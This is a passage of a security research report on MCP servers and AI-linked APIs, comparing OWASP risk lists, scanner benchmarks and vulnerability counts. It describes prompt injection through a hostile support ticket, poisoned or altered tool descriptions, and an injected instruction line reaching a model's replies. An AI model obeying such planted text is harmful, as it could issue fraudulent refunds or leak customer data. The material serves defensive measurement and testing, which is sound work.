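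The next table matches the shop's flaws to the closest entries, though which entry is closest is a matter of judgement. The API list's names come from Palo Alto Networks' *Demystifying API Security*, the LLM list's from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and the agentic list's from slides by its co-lead, Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*.

| Flaw | API list (2023) | LLM list (2026) | Agentic list (2026) | MCP list (beta) |
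|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ownership check | Broken Object Level Authorization | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Identity & Privilege Abuse | Insufficient Authentication & Authorization |
| Hostile ticket | No close entry | Prompt Injection; Excessive Agency | Agent Goal Hijack; Tool Misuse & Exploitation | Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads |
| Unfiltered HTML | No close entry | Improper Output Handling | No close entry | No close entry |
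| MCP server without a login | Broken Authentication | No close entry | Identity & Privilege Abuse, loosely | Insufficient Authentication & Authorization |
| Changed tool description | Unsafe Consumption of APIs, loosely | Supply Chain | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Tool Poisoning |

No single list covers all five flaws. The API and LLM lists together do, though the courier's changed description fits both only broadly. The API list mainly concerns the shop's endpoints and the services they depend on. The LLM list adds the text that enters and leaves the model. The agentic list covers the model's actions through the host and its tools, and the MCP list focuses on the servers, their credentials and the context they supply.

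The fraudulent refund seems to fit the API list's entry on Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows. That entry includes most threats that rate limiting can reduce, according to the release notes quoted in Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks*, but a single fraudulent refund doesn't exceed any sensible rate limit.

Risks with similar names can also need different tests. The API list's Unrestricted Resource Consumption and the LLM list's Unbounded Consumption both concern attackers who use up resources. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* explains that the newer LLM entry concentrates on requests that are easy to send but cause heavy computation, and that chains of MCP tools multiply that computation. Even Maya's simple request took ten exchanges behind the scenes. A test of the API entry might send 10,000 messages to see whether the shop blocks them, while a test of the LLM entry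 would look for the single message that costs the shop the most.

The entries overlap, so the number of risk classes in a test report can be misleading. The hostile ticket fits Agent Goal Hijack and Tool Misuse & Exploitation in the agentic list. It also fits Memory & Context Poisoning, because the assistant searches a store of past tickets in which the attacker has planted text. A report could count this one successful attack as three risk classes tested. The list's entry on insecure communication between agents can't apply to the shop, which has only one agent, so a claim to have tested all ten entries would be questionable.

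Shen and colleagues argue that both the 2025 LLM list and the agentic list are too broad for MCP. A tool description that changes after approval falls under several agentic entries but matches none exactly. This makes repair harder, because a developer can't tell from the label "supply chain" that the host should hold changed descriptions for review.

A contract that promises a test against "the LLM Top 10" should also state the edition, because the list changed between 2025 and 2026. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. Improper output handling, which covers the unfiltered HTML, fell from fifth to tenth. System prompt leakage became the broader "hidden context exposure", which also covers tool descriptions. SC Media reports that OWASP advises developers to assume attackers can discover this hidden text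 and not to rely on it alone to enforce a policy. If the shop's refund limit exists only as a sentence in the system prompt, a tester should report this weakness even if the model obeyed the limit throughout the test.

Invicti's *What's missing from the OWASP API Security Top 10 2023* argues that the API list has limited use for testing because most of its entries are business-logic risks that only manual testing can identify. Invicti sells a scanner and would have liked more coverage of malicious input. Its point about logic holds for the shop's refund, but "only manual" is too strong for the list's first entry, which covers missing ownership checks. *AuthProbe*, which uses several accounts and aims for a low rate of false positives, reports automatically finding every missing ownership check in its test application. The application was the researchers' own, so the result shows that automation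 is possible but is little evidence of how well it works elsewhere.

### How conventional tools are changing

Conventional API tools can adapt to MCP fairly easily because they can use a server's response to `tools/list` as a description of its interface, much as they use an OpenAPI document for an ordinary API. Given the address of the shop's server, a scanner could discover that `read_order` takes a number and then try other numbers.

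StackHawk, which sells an API scanner called HawkScan, now offers to scan remote MCP servers in this way. An undated promotional article in TechBullion says that the scanner sends requests to running servers and looks for familiar web flaws: injection, broken authentication, data exposure and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send web requests on their behalf. In the shop, the scanner might find the missing login and perhaps the exposed orders. The article doesn't claim that the scanner tests for prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions. It gives no detection figures, and it wrongly expands MCP as "Model-Connection Protocol".

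PortSwigger takes a similar approach in its training material, which states that "an MCP server is a web API" and teaches testers to send requests directly to one with Burp Suite. Besides flaws in tools, the course covers resources, prompts, OAuth, and authentication that "fails open", meaning it lets callers in when a check goes wrong. It also covers servers that accept a session number as proof of identity, a flaw that concerns only servers still using a version of MCP with sessions. PortSwigger teaches attacks against language models in websites in a separate course, so a tester who takes only the MCP course learns to test the shop's server but not the assistant that uses it.

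### How conventional tools perform on known flaws

The best measurements concern static analysis. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) tests several static analyzers on 32 confirmed flaws in MCP servers, collected from public vulnerability records and security reports. CodeQL found 1, Semgrep found 8 and Snyk Code, a commercial product, found 10. The researchers' own analyzer, designed to trace data into and out of MCP tools, found 30.

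The conventional tools missed flaws for different reasons. CodeQL's default settings don't treat the inputs of an MCP tool as outside data, so it didn't trace them. Semgrep found mistakes visible in one place but didn't follow data through helper functions. Snyk Code recognises the official MCP software development kits, which explains its higher score, but it also missed longer paths through the code. The 32 flaws included one in mcp-markdownify-server that let a tool read any file, and both Semgrep and Snyk Code found it.

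Most of these 32 flaws are ordinary, such as running a command or reading a file that an attacker chose. Conventional tools can therefore miss familiar mistakes just because the data arrives through MCP. The figures may understate what the tools achieve in practice, because any flaw that developers used Semgrep to fix before releasing their server would never have reached the public records. The collection contains no harmless code, so it can't show how many false positives each tool produces.

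Zhang and colleagues' benchmark has 22 code and configuration samples with 42 known flaws. Some of the flaws depend on what the model reads, such as poisoned tool descriptions and descriptions that change after approval. Semgrep found 10 of the 42 flaws, or 24%. Bandit found 11. The researchers report its recall as 29.7%, but its hits and misses add up to only 37 flaws. Out of 42, its recall would be 26%. Neither tool raised a false alarm or found any of the MCP configuration flaws.

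This matches the expected result for the courier's description in the shop, but the researchers wrote the benchmark to evaluate their own scanner and included files that Bandit and Semgrep weren't built to interpret, which explains a zero on those files. Even the researchers' scanner only reads code and configuration. It doesn't run any prompt injections, so finding 40 of the 42 flaws wouldn't show whether the shop's assistant obeys a hostile ticket.

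Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement of dynamic scanners on applications with known flaws in the model's behaviour. Such a study could run a conventional scanner against Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's test application, which already has a set of defined attacks, including one that arrives through a tool's data.

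## How many published API vulnerabilities involve AI?

About 7% of the API vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 involve AI, according to the largest published count. The same count also gives a figure of 36%, but that measures something else. Public vulnerability records list flaws that people found and reported in thousands of products, so they cover far more software than experiments with testing tools, which examine a few chosen programs.

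### Seven per cent and 36%

Wallarm collected 67,058 security bulletins published in 2025 and sorted them by topic. It classed 11,053 as API-related and 2,185 as AI-related, with 786 in both groups. Dividing the overlap by each group in turn gives two shares:

$$\frac{786}{2{,}185} \approx 36\% \qquad\qquad \frac{786}{11{,}053} \approx 7.1\%$$

Wallarm reports the share of AI vulnerabilities that involve an API in its summary, but never calculates the share of API vulnerabilities that involve AI, which is about 7%. The second figure would be more useful to a company with a long list of API flaws to fix.

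Of the 64,873 bulletins that Wallarm did not class as AI-related, 16% involve an API, compared with 36% of the AI-related ones, so an AI-related bulletin is a little over twice as likely to involve an API.

The company's quarterly figures show similar shares. Wallarm's *When APIs Become Attack Paths* (2025) reports that 121 of the 1,602 API vulnerabilities in the third quarter of 2025 involved AI. The figures for the earlier quarters are from Wallarm's *API ThreatStats Report Q1 2025* (2025) and *API ThreatStats Report Q2 2025* (2025).

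| Period in 2025 | API vulnerabilities | Of these, AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 582 | 19 | 3.3% |
| Second quarter, as first published | 639 | 34 | 5.3% |
| Second quarter, as restated | about 1,335 | 77 | 5.8% |
| Third quarter | 1,602 | 121 | 7.6% |
| Whole year | 11,053 | 786 | 7.1% |

The restated figures come from the third-quarter article, which gives the earlier AI count as 77 and describes 1,602 API vulnerabilities as a 20% rise. That rise implies about 1,335 API vulnerabilities in the second quarter, twice as many as Wallarm first published.

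Wallarm's quarterly figures are hard to reconcile with its annual total. The latest figures for the first three quarters add up to 3,519 API vulnerabilities, which leaves 7,534 for the fourth, nearly five times as many as in the third. AI-related vulnerabilities would have to increase by the same factor, from 121 to 569. It is more likely that Wallarm changed what it counted. The most common type of flaw also changed, from security misconfiguration in the third quarter (605 cases) to broken object-level authorisation in the annual report.

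AI's share of Wallarm's API vulnerability records stayed near 7% while the total grew several times over, so 7% is a fair summary of how the company classified records in late 2025. The rise from 3.3% earlier in the year is weaker evidence because Wallarm had revised its numbers by then.

### How 99% became 36%

Wallarm's *Annual 2025 API ThreatStats Report* (2025) counts 439 AI-related vulnerabilities in 2024 and ties 98.9% of them to APIs. Wallarm's next annual report puts the share tied to APIs at 77% for 2024 and 36% for 2025. A reader who compares the two reports might think that AI flaws are moving away from APIs.

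The first two figures differ because they use different definitions. In the earlier report, 77.4% of the AI vulnerabilities were "directly" related to APIs, for example because an AI product's API had weak authentication. Another 21.5% were "indirectly" related, such as flaws in a separate login service that the product reached through an API, bringing the total to 98.9%. The later report gives only the direct share, which is the better comparison for 36%, though Wallarm doesn't confirm that it applied the same test in both years.

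It then miscalculates the growth in vulnerabilities related to both AI and APIs, reporting a 79% rise from 439 to 786. But 439 was the number of all AI vulnerabilities in 2024, including those with no API connection.

| Starting point for 2024 | Number | Growth to 786 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI vulnerabilities, as Wallarm calculated | 439 | 79% |
| Directly or indirectly API-related | 434 | 81% |
| Directly API-related only | 340 | 131% |

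A chart in the same report does use 434, but it labels the 2025 bar 768 instead of 786. If "API-related" in 2025 means the same thing as "directly" did a year earlier, the overlap more than doubled and Wallarm understated the growth.

Another Wallarm figure shows how much the answer depends on the material examined. For its first-quarter report, Wallarm used keywords to select 2,869 security issues from the public code repositories of AI agent projects, and classed 65% as API-related. The most common weakness among them was the use of third-party components that are no longer maintained. Most people would call that a failure to keep software up to date, whether or not the project has an API.

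### Two companies, one total and very different growth

A second company's count agrees closely with Wallarm's for 2025. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, report 2,130 AI-related CVE records for the year on behalf of TrendAI, which belongs to the security company Trend Micro. Wallarm has 2,185. Yet one describes a rise of 34.6% and the other a rise of 398%. Each company's starting point follows from its own figures:

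$$\frac{2{,}130}{1.346} \approx 1{,}583 \qquad\qquad \frac{2{,}185}{4.98} \approx 439$$

The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about earlier years. If Wallarm had started from 1,583, it would have reported growth of 38%. The gap is even wider for the year before that.

| Year | Wallarm's AI count | Girnus and colleagues' AI count |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39 | 692 |
| 2024 | 439 | 1,583 |
| 2025 | 2,185 | 2,130 |

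The count of 39 AI flaws in 2023 must have used a narrower standard than the count of 692. Much of the difference comes from hardware-related flaws. Girnus and colleagues include drivers and other software for the graphics chips that run AI models, which make up 51.4% of their records from 2018 to 2025. Wallarm's 2024 collection can have included very few of these, because only 1.1% of its flaws had no API connection, and that share covers all flaws triggered directly by local files, configurations or hardware. The ten products with the most flaws in that collection were all AI software, led by PaddlePaddle, a toolkit for building models.

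Wallarm doesn't publish its rule for 2025, so the close match in that year's totals could come from a broader definition or from chance. A broader definition would also help explain the fall from 77% to 36%, because including flaws in drivers and similar software enlarges the AI group without adding many APIs. Wallarm says the opposite in its chart caption, that its definitions "tightened", but doesn't explain which ones.

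The two companies also use datasets of different sizes. Girnus and colleagues' database has 48,164 CVE records for 2025, while Wallarm's has 67,058 bulletins. Nearly equal AI totals therefore make up 4.4% of the first dataset and 3.3% of the second.

For a service like the shop's, software for language models matters more than graphics drivers. Girnus and colleagues counted 419 records for language-model software in 2024 and 756 in 2025, a rise of 80%. Records for agent software grew faster, from 74 to 263. These counts are better evidence of growth than Wallarm's 398% because the same method was used for both years. But part of any rise reflects the general increase in reporting. The total number of CVE records grew by 17.9% that year, and growth at that rate would account for about half of the additional AI records.

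Girnus and colleagues forecast between 2,800 and 3,600 AI-related records for 2026. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), from VulnCheck, a company that sells information about attacks, allows a rough check. Its figures imply about 35,000 new CVE records of all kinds in the first half of the year. If AI's share has stayed at 4.4%, around 1,560 of those are AI-related, and a second half at the same rate would put the year's total within the forecast range.

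### Did MCP software have 315 flaws, or 24?

Wallarm classed 315 of the AI vulnerabilities from 2025 as related to MCP. Girnus and colleagues found 95. He, Patel and Wang (2026) read individual records the most carefully and counted 24 in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, even though they also included January and February 2026.

They searched the CVE database for "MCP" and "Model Context Protocol" and then removed records in stages.

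| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | | 119 |
| Drop duplicates and records marked as reserved or rejected | 11 | 108 |
| Drop records where "MCP" means something else | 72 | 36 |
| Drop records that mention the protocol only in passing | 8 | 28 |
| Drop incomplete or unconfirmed records | 4 | 24 |

The acronym MCP is also used in chip packaging, the Linux kernel, industrial control systems and healthcare, and two-thirds of the valid matches came from such fields. Mistaken matches of this kind can't fully explain Wallarm's 315, because He and colleagues' search returned only 119 records before they removed any. Wallarm must have searched more material or accepted looser connections to MCP, but it didn't report how it identified the 315.

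The figure of 24 from He and colleagues is too low. They say they kept every high-severity case known from public advisories, but their list omits two critical flaws that their own paper mentions. One is CVE-2025-49596, in the official MCP Inspector, a program for examining servers. The other is CVE-2025-6514, the flaw in mcp-remote that let a hostile server run commands on a user's computer. The list also omits the file-reading flaw in mcp-markdownify-server. The collection behind *Unsafe by Flow* has 32 confirmed flaws in MCP servers alone. The figure of 95 from Girnus and colleagues is probably the most accurate. They used keywords to select candidates and a language model to check them, though they give no error rate for the check.

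The 24 cases do give a useful picture of what goes wrong in MCP software:

| Type of flaw | Cases |
|---|---|
| Command injection: input becomes part of a system command | 7 |
| Path traversal: a request reaches files outside the permitted folder | 5 |
| Other ways to run an attacker's code | 4 |
| Unauthorised access | 2 |
| DNS rebinding: a hostile website reaches a server on the visitor's own machine | 2 |
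| Other types, one case each | 4 |

Eleven of the flaws are in servers, eight in clients and five in software development kits. The list by He and colleagues doesn't support the split they describe, in which servers mishandle their inputs while clients and kits tend to have weak access control and similar problems. Command injection and other code execution account for eight of the 13 flaws in clients and kits, but only three of the 11 in servers. The main difference is path traversal, as all five cases are in servers.

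A flaw in mcp-server-git, Anthropic's server for working with code repositories, shows the usual pattern. The server passed values from a tool request to Git without checking them, so an attacker could add extra options and run commands. The attacker could send the request directly or plant text that led a model to send it. Orval, a program that writes client code from API descriptions, had a flaw that could be exploited without a running service. It copied a description's summary text into the code it produced, so a developer who gave it a hostile description would run the attacker's code while building the client.

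He and colleagues rate 21 of the 24 (87.5%) as critical or high in severity, while Girnus and colleagues give 38.2% for MCP servers. Part of the gap comes from records with no severity score, which Girnus and colleagues count in the total. Across all their AI records, severe flaws make up 26.2% of the total but 48.9% of those with a score. He and colleagues removed incomplete records, which may have included unscored ones.

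The paper's dataset can't show whether MCP flaws are becoming more common, because 20 of its 24 records give only the year of disclosure. The paper's software turns a bare "2025" into 1 January 2025, which creates an apparent burst of 14 flaws that month. The paper warns readers about this and about the small size of the collection. The dataset has since grown beyond the 24 cases in the paper.

### How many of these flaws do attackers use?

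The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and it added 245 entries in 2025. Wallarm sorted them by fixed rules that combine keywords, product type, weakness type and whether an attack works over a network. It classed 106 as API-related, 58 as AI-related and 21 as both.

By this sorting, 20% of the exploited API flaws involve AI, almost three times the share among published ones. Wallarm instead emphasises its calculation that 36% of the exploited AI flaws involve an API, and argues that the match with the 36% among published flaws is no coincidence. That share rests on only 58 entries, however, so reclassifying three of them would move it by five percentage points. Among exploited flaws, the comparison also counts against Wallarm's argument, because 45% of the 187 entries that it did not class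 as AI-related involve an API, a higher share than among the AI flaws.

Wallarm's sorting is doubtful because its counts are inconsistent. In its quarterly publications, Wallarm classed 15 of 73 new entries as API-related, then 13 of 59, then 8 of 51, for a total of 36 out of 183. Only 62 entries remained for the last quarter, but Wallarm would have needed 70 API-related ones to reach its annual count of 106. It must have applied a wider definition to the whole year. The promotional page for Wallarm's *API ThreatStats Report Q3 2025* (2025) even presents all 51 entries from that quarter as exploited API vulnerabilities.

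Wallarm doesn't list the 58 of CISA's 245 entries that it considers AI-related, and nobody appears to have published an independent classification of the 245. The closest comparison is VulnCheck's larger catalogue of exploited flaws, which gained 495 entries in the first half of 2026, 28 of them (5.7%) in AI products. At that rate, CISA's 245 entries would include about 14 such flaws. The catalogues and periods differ, but VulnCheck saw attacks on AI products increase in 2026, so Wallarm's 24% share for 2025 is hard to believe unless "AI-related" extends well beyond AI products. A keyword rule could produce that share by counting ordinary products whose descriptions mention AI.

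*Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) lists one flaw in the agent builder Langflow that attackers had used before 2026, and 11 more added by mid-August 2026. CISA's catalogue had only six of the 12, and it listed one flaw five months later than VulnCheck did. Anyone who relies on that catalogue alone will learn about some attacks on AI software late or not at all.

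Reiter and colleagues also ran vulnerable copies of Langflow as decoys and watched what intruders did. One stole login details, and another used the machine to mine cryptocurrency and search for further targets. They got in through flaws such as a missing login check and an unsafe file upload, neither of which required manipulating a language model.

Another 2026 count, Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, uses a looser standard of evidence. It tracks more than 1,250 CVE records across 50 AI products and puts the exploited share at 4.2%. Expel, which monitors companies' systems for attacks, accepts demonstration code and scores that predict exploitation as evidence, so some of the vulnerabilities in that 4.2% may never have been used in a real attack. The count also misses some exploited vulnerabilities. It includes six for Langflow, half of Reiter and colleagues' total.

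The number of flaws discovered with AI is a separate figure. By mid-2026, VulnCheck had traced 1,061 CVE records to AI-assisted research and knew of attacks using 14 of them. Many of the affected products, such as Windows and the Linux kernel, are not AI software.

### Flaws that never get a record

The counts above would not include any of the five flaws in the kitchen shop's assistant, because the shop runs its own code on its own servers. A survey could therefore report no AI flaws in shops like this one even if all of them were paying fraudulent refunds.

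Flaws in hosted services sometimes become public in other ways. Asana, a project-management software company, disclosed in 2025 that its MCP server had exposed data to users in other organisations. Wallarm ranked this first among that quarter's API breaches and put the number of affected customer projects at more than 1,000. It counted 60 API-related breaches in all of 2025, nine of them (15%) at AI platforms and makers of AI tools. The 15% is based on the victims' industry, so it is little evidence of how often a model was involved. The list also includes events that may have harmed nobody, such as a bug in LangSmith, a service for developers of AI applications, that "could expose" keys and data according to the headline Wallarm cites.

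Multi-step attacks are also hard to see in these records. Wallarm reports that an attacker can exploit 97% of API vulnerabilities with a single request, and it calls multi-step attacks statistically insignificant. But a CVE record normally describes one flaw in one product, so no single product's record would describe the shop's refund fraud, however often it happened.

Even a flaw in downloadable software can take a long time to reach the database. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from a project in which its models searched other people's software for flaws. By mid-2026, 126 of them, about one in 180, had become published CVE records. Some of the others may turn out to be harmless, and some may still be awaiting a repair.

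Finally, a supplier may not accept that something is a flaw. Many software companies can issue CVE records for their own products, so their opinion affects whether a reported flaw gets one. In April 2026, OX Security, which sells application security, and Anthropic disagreed publicly about whether a behavior of Anthropic's MCP development kits was a flaw. An MCP host starts a local server by running a command from its configuration, and the kits run whatever command they are given, even if it doesn't start an MCP server.

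OX Security called this a design flaw. Some products let users add servers through a web page or import someone else's configuration, and anyone who can influence that entry can run commands on the machine. OX wanted Anthropic to fix the problem in the kits so that every product built on them would be safer. Anthropic regarded the behaviour as expected and declined to change it. The entry is meant to start a program, and Anthropic holds developers responsible for checking configurations they accept from other people.

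The public records partly support each position. The dataset from He and colleagues includes a flaw in Flowise, another program for building agents. Expel explains that Flowise passed a user's server configuration to the system's command line without checking it. The dataset also lists LibreChat, a chat application that was too permissive about which commands it ran, and Dive, a desktop host in which a malicious link could install a server without proper confirmation. Each product's developers could have prevented their own flaw, which is consistent with Anthropic's argument. But when separate teams keep making related mistakes, a safer default in the kits would probably prevent some of them, as OX argues.

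The maintainers of the MCP kits have changed an unsafe default before. The TypeScript kit left its protection against DNS rebinding off by default, which could let a malicious web page reach a server on a developer's machine. The flaw was recorded as CVE-2025-66414, and version 1.24.0 turned the protection on. That attack didn't require the developer to accept a configuration from anyone.

The outcome of such a dispute affects the statistics. Anthropic's view is that each product that runs a stranger's command has its own flaw and the kits have none, while OX counts a flaw in the kits as well. If nobody has filed a CVE record for a host that runs any command in an imported configuration, a tester who checks only published records could pass it.

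## How common are security flaws in MCP servers?

About 40% of the MCP servers that researchers have found on the open internet let anyone use their tools without a login. Exploitable coding mistakes seem much rarer, affecting a few percent of repositories according to the best evidence from published source code. Other published figures range from 0.03% to 91.8% because the surveys examined different sets of servers and defined flaws differently.

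These surveys check each server in a collection for flaws, so we can calculate a rate from them, which we can't do from counts of CVE records. However, the published rates often use the wrong denominator.

### Flaws in published source code

Thousands of developers publish the code of their MCP servers, and scanning that code takes less effort than testing running servers. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the most quoted figures, which are that 7.2% of servers have general vulnerabilities and 5.5% show tool poisoning. The abstract gives both percentages alongside a total of 1,899 servers, but neither is based on a sample of that size.

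The researchers collected 1,899 servers in March 2025, some from a list that Anthropic maintained and the rest by searching GitHub for code that uses an MCP development kit. They kept the 583 that had at least ten stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. SonarQube, a general-purpose static analyzer, reported vulnerabilities in 42 of them, or 7.2%. Half of the 42 had passwords or access keys in their published files.

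The 5.5% figure for tool poisoning comes from a much smaller sample. The researchers scanned tool descriptions with a program called mcp-scan, which required them to install each server and supply its credentials first. They picked 83 servers at random and got results for 73. Four of those had what the paper calls "potential" tool poisoning. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%.

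Hasan and colleagues kept the same wording in their April 2026 revision. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the error, citing "tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 servers", which would be 104 servers instead of four.

A larger survey found a lower rate. In the summer of 2025, Li and Gao collected 67,057 entries from six registries (public catalogues of servers). They ran their scanner, MCPInspect, only on servers from the four registries that link to code stored elsewhere. It reported exploitable vulnerabilities in 833 servers, or 1.6% of the 52,539 entries in those four registries, and suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions in 18, or 0.03%.

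A server listed in a registry may have no users. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 valid projects from six marketplaces and classed more than half as low-value or abandoned. The same server can also appear in several registries.

Abandoned entries create a risk that a code scanner can't detect. Li and Gao found 212 entries that linked to deleted GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register again. Another 304 linked to the old names of renamed accounts. An attacker who registered one of these names could put a hostile server behind an entry that people already trusted. Together, these 516 entries make up about 1% of the four registries.

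In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) set a much stricter standard of proof, counting a flaw only if an attack has an observable effect. Their program first traces data from a tool's inputs to dangerous operations in the code. A language model then writes a plain-English request intended to exploit the suspected flaw, and the program gives it to an agent connected to the server. If the agent chooses the wrong tool or alters the hostile value, the program rewrites the request and tries again.

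The 39,884 repositories contained at least 106 new flaws that met this standard, or about 0.27 per 100 repositories. The program looks only for command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery, so it misses other flaws such as SQL injection and missing logins. The total also leaves out flaws that were already public.

Some flaws are also harder to confirm when the attack has to pass through a model. In a server called context-sync, the agent kept rewriting the hostile value as a harmless one, and the program needed eight rounds to get it through. An attacker who could reach that server directly wouldn't have needed to get the value past a model.

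### From 17,558 warnings to 93 flaws

A survey that relies on AI reviewers can produce a far higher count of flaws than one that requires proof. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser describe a TrendAI search of 19,077 repositories where each round of checking removed some findings.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| An agent using Google's Gemini model reads the code | 17,558 |
| The same model reviews the findings and removes obvious mistakes | Just over 15,000 |
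| The researchers draw a random sample | 2,287 |
| An agent using a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checks the sample | 438 |
| People check what is left | 93 |

When the model reviewed its own findings, it removed only about one in seven. A different model rejected four-fifths of the sample, and people then rejected almost four-fifths of the findings it had kept. In many of the rejected findings, the agent had ignored the surrounding program. For example, it would report that an attacker could use SQL injection to change a database when the server already let its users change it.

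The 93 confirmed flaws are 4.1% of the 2,287 sampled findings. Oliveira and Fiser multiply this rate by 19,000 repositories and estimate about 770 exploitable vulnerabilities. But 4.1% is a share of findings, so it should be multiplied by the 15,000 or so findings that survived the second stage. The 93 flaws were in 68 repositories, which gives a rough limit on how many repositories have one:

$$15{,}000 \times \frac{93}{2{,}287} \approx 610 \text{ flaws} \qquad\qquad 610 \times \frac{68}{93} \approx 446 \text{ repositories}$$

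That is 2.3% of the 19,077. The actual number is probably lower, because a random sample often catches only one of several flaws in the same repository. But nobody checked the 1,849 findings that the Claude agent rejected. The researchers allow that it may have rejected 40% of the real flaws, which would raise the limit to 3.9%. Any flaws that the first agent missed would add to that.

These estimates leave out servers whose only fault is missing authentication. TrendAI's follow-up article, *Stars Don’t Save You*, matched the earlier findings to 9,695 servers and reports issues in 5,832 of them, or 60%. For 3,573 of those, the only issue was missing authentication. Excluding them leaves 2,259 servers, or 23% of the total.

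The 23% is better understood as the share of servers that an AI reviewer flagged. The article says that these 2,259 servers have "confirmed security issues", but the issues come from the same AI search in which people confirmed only 4% of a sample, and the article doesn't describe any further manual checking.

VirusTotal (2025), a malware-checking service owned by Google, had the same difficulty when its AI reviewer flagged 1,408 of 17,845 repositories (7.9%). Some of the flagged repositories were demonstrations by security researchers. Others were tiny teaching examples that the AI labeled "likely malicious" because they lacked basic protections.

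### How many live servers have no login?

Source code doesn't show how people set up a server once they put it online, so Zhou and colleagues looked for running servers with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. They found 28,715 possible MCP servers and sent each one a handshake message, and 7,973 replied as MCP servers do. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

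| How callers get access | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No login | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

Padilla's study reports a much higher figure, with 91.8% of tested servers (380 of 414) lacking OAuth. That group includes servers that require a fixed token or an API key, so 91.8% isn't the share without a login. In the third of four scans, Padilla found that 106 of 464 servers had tools that anyone could call without a credential.

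| Measure | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 69.6% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |
| No login of any kind | 40.6% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464 |

Padilla therefore found more servers without OAuth than Zhou and colleagues did, but fewer with no login at all. The paper's discussion obscures this difference by referring to "the 91.8% rate of unauthenticated servers". However, it notes that many of the fixed tokens in its security advisories were predictable or empty, and such tokens are hardly better than no login.

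Padilla's selection of servers also raised the 91.8% figure. Padilla excluded any server that answered the first message with an authentication error. Servers with OAuth often do this, so the method removed many servers that would have lowered the figure. Zhou and colleagues' 40.6% is the better estimate of how many reachable servers have no login, because their sample is far larger and they report all three types of access.

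A missing login doesn't always put anything valuable at risk. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the open servers, of unstated size, and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone could search more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses.

Login systems can also have flaws. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. The most common flaw, found in 114 servers, lets anyone register a client application and choose the web address that will receive its users' login codes. An attacker can register their own address and send someone a link. If that person logs in and approves the request, the attacker receives the code and can exchange it for access to the account. On 72 of the servers, the approval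 page didn't show where the code would go.

The result of 119 out of 119 applies to a narrow group of servers. The researchers started with 2,428 OAuth servers and kept the 1,118 that appeared to let applications register themselves, because they couldn't automate tests of the others. They then removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test, including 316 with strict company access controls, which may well have been more secure than those that remained.

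### Padilla's tests of 414 live servers

Padilla went beyond checking logins and tested how tools on live servers handled hostile input. Padilla's discovery program, Petrel, searched eleven sources, including MCP server directories such as Smithery. In four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026, it confirmed 640 different servers, about 3% of the 21,000 endpoints the scanning company Censys counted in May.

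Of these, 414 went through the full set of tests. The others refused every message, sent replies that the program couldn't use, or had gone offline.

Corvus, the testing program, has 34 modules. Thirteen examine what a server publishes about itself, including by comparing tool descriptions with 47 phrasings typical of prompt injection. The other 21 send requests that, for example, put fragments of system commands into tool inputs or ask for files outside the permitted folder. Corvus gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100, with the lowest scores for text that merely matches a pattern. Padilla manually checked findings that scored 70 or more.

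| Type of flaw | Servers affected | Share of 414 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or missing authentication | 380 | 91.8% |
| Accepts malformed protocol messages | 52 | 12.6% |
| Tool poisoning | 47 | 11.4% |
| Command injection (including SQL) | 38 | 9.2% |
| Accepts inputs that its schema should exclude | 31 | 7.5% |
| Server-side request forgery | 29 | 7.0% |
| Manipulated resource addresses | 24 | 5.8% |
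| Prompt injection through tool output | 22 | 5.3% |
| Exposed tokens | 18 | 4.3% |
| Signs of supply-chain risk | 14 | 3.4% |

These figures come from the program, and a server can appear in several rows. Padilla hasn't yet measured how often each module is wrong and asks readers to treat the counts as estimates. The table contains 275 findings outside the authentication row, while the study reports 68 vulnerabilities that passed manual checks. Some of the remaining findings may be real faults that are too minor to report, such as a server accepting a malformed message.

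Dividing 68 reportable vulnerabilities by 414 servers gives about 16 per 100 servers. This rate may be too high because some of the vulnerabilities may have come from earlier work. The paper attributes all 68 to the tested servers, but it also reports that they came from about ten weeks of research, and the four scans took only ten days. At the time of writing, 49 of the 68 were still confidential while developers prepared fixes, so outsiders could check only 19.

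Padilla concludes that a document server called epwforge could reach cloud credentials, but the paper's evidence only partly supports this. The server had a tool that fetched any web address, and Padilla gave it the internal address where Amazon's cloud keeps credentials for the machines it hosts. The server took 11.9 seconds to respond, compared with 0.3 seconds for an address that leads nowhere. The delay is good evidence that the tool tried to contact the internal address, which it should have refused to do. It doesn't establish that the credentials were within reach, because a connection that gets no answer can take just as long to time out.

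In another case, a server called frootai inserted whatever a user typed into the instructions it gave to a language model. Padilla added a line that looked like the start of a new set of instructions, and the inserted text then appeared in the model's replies.

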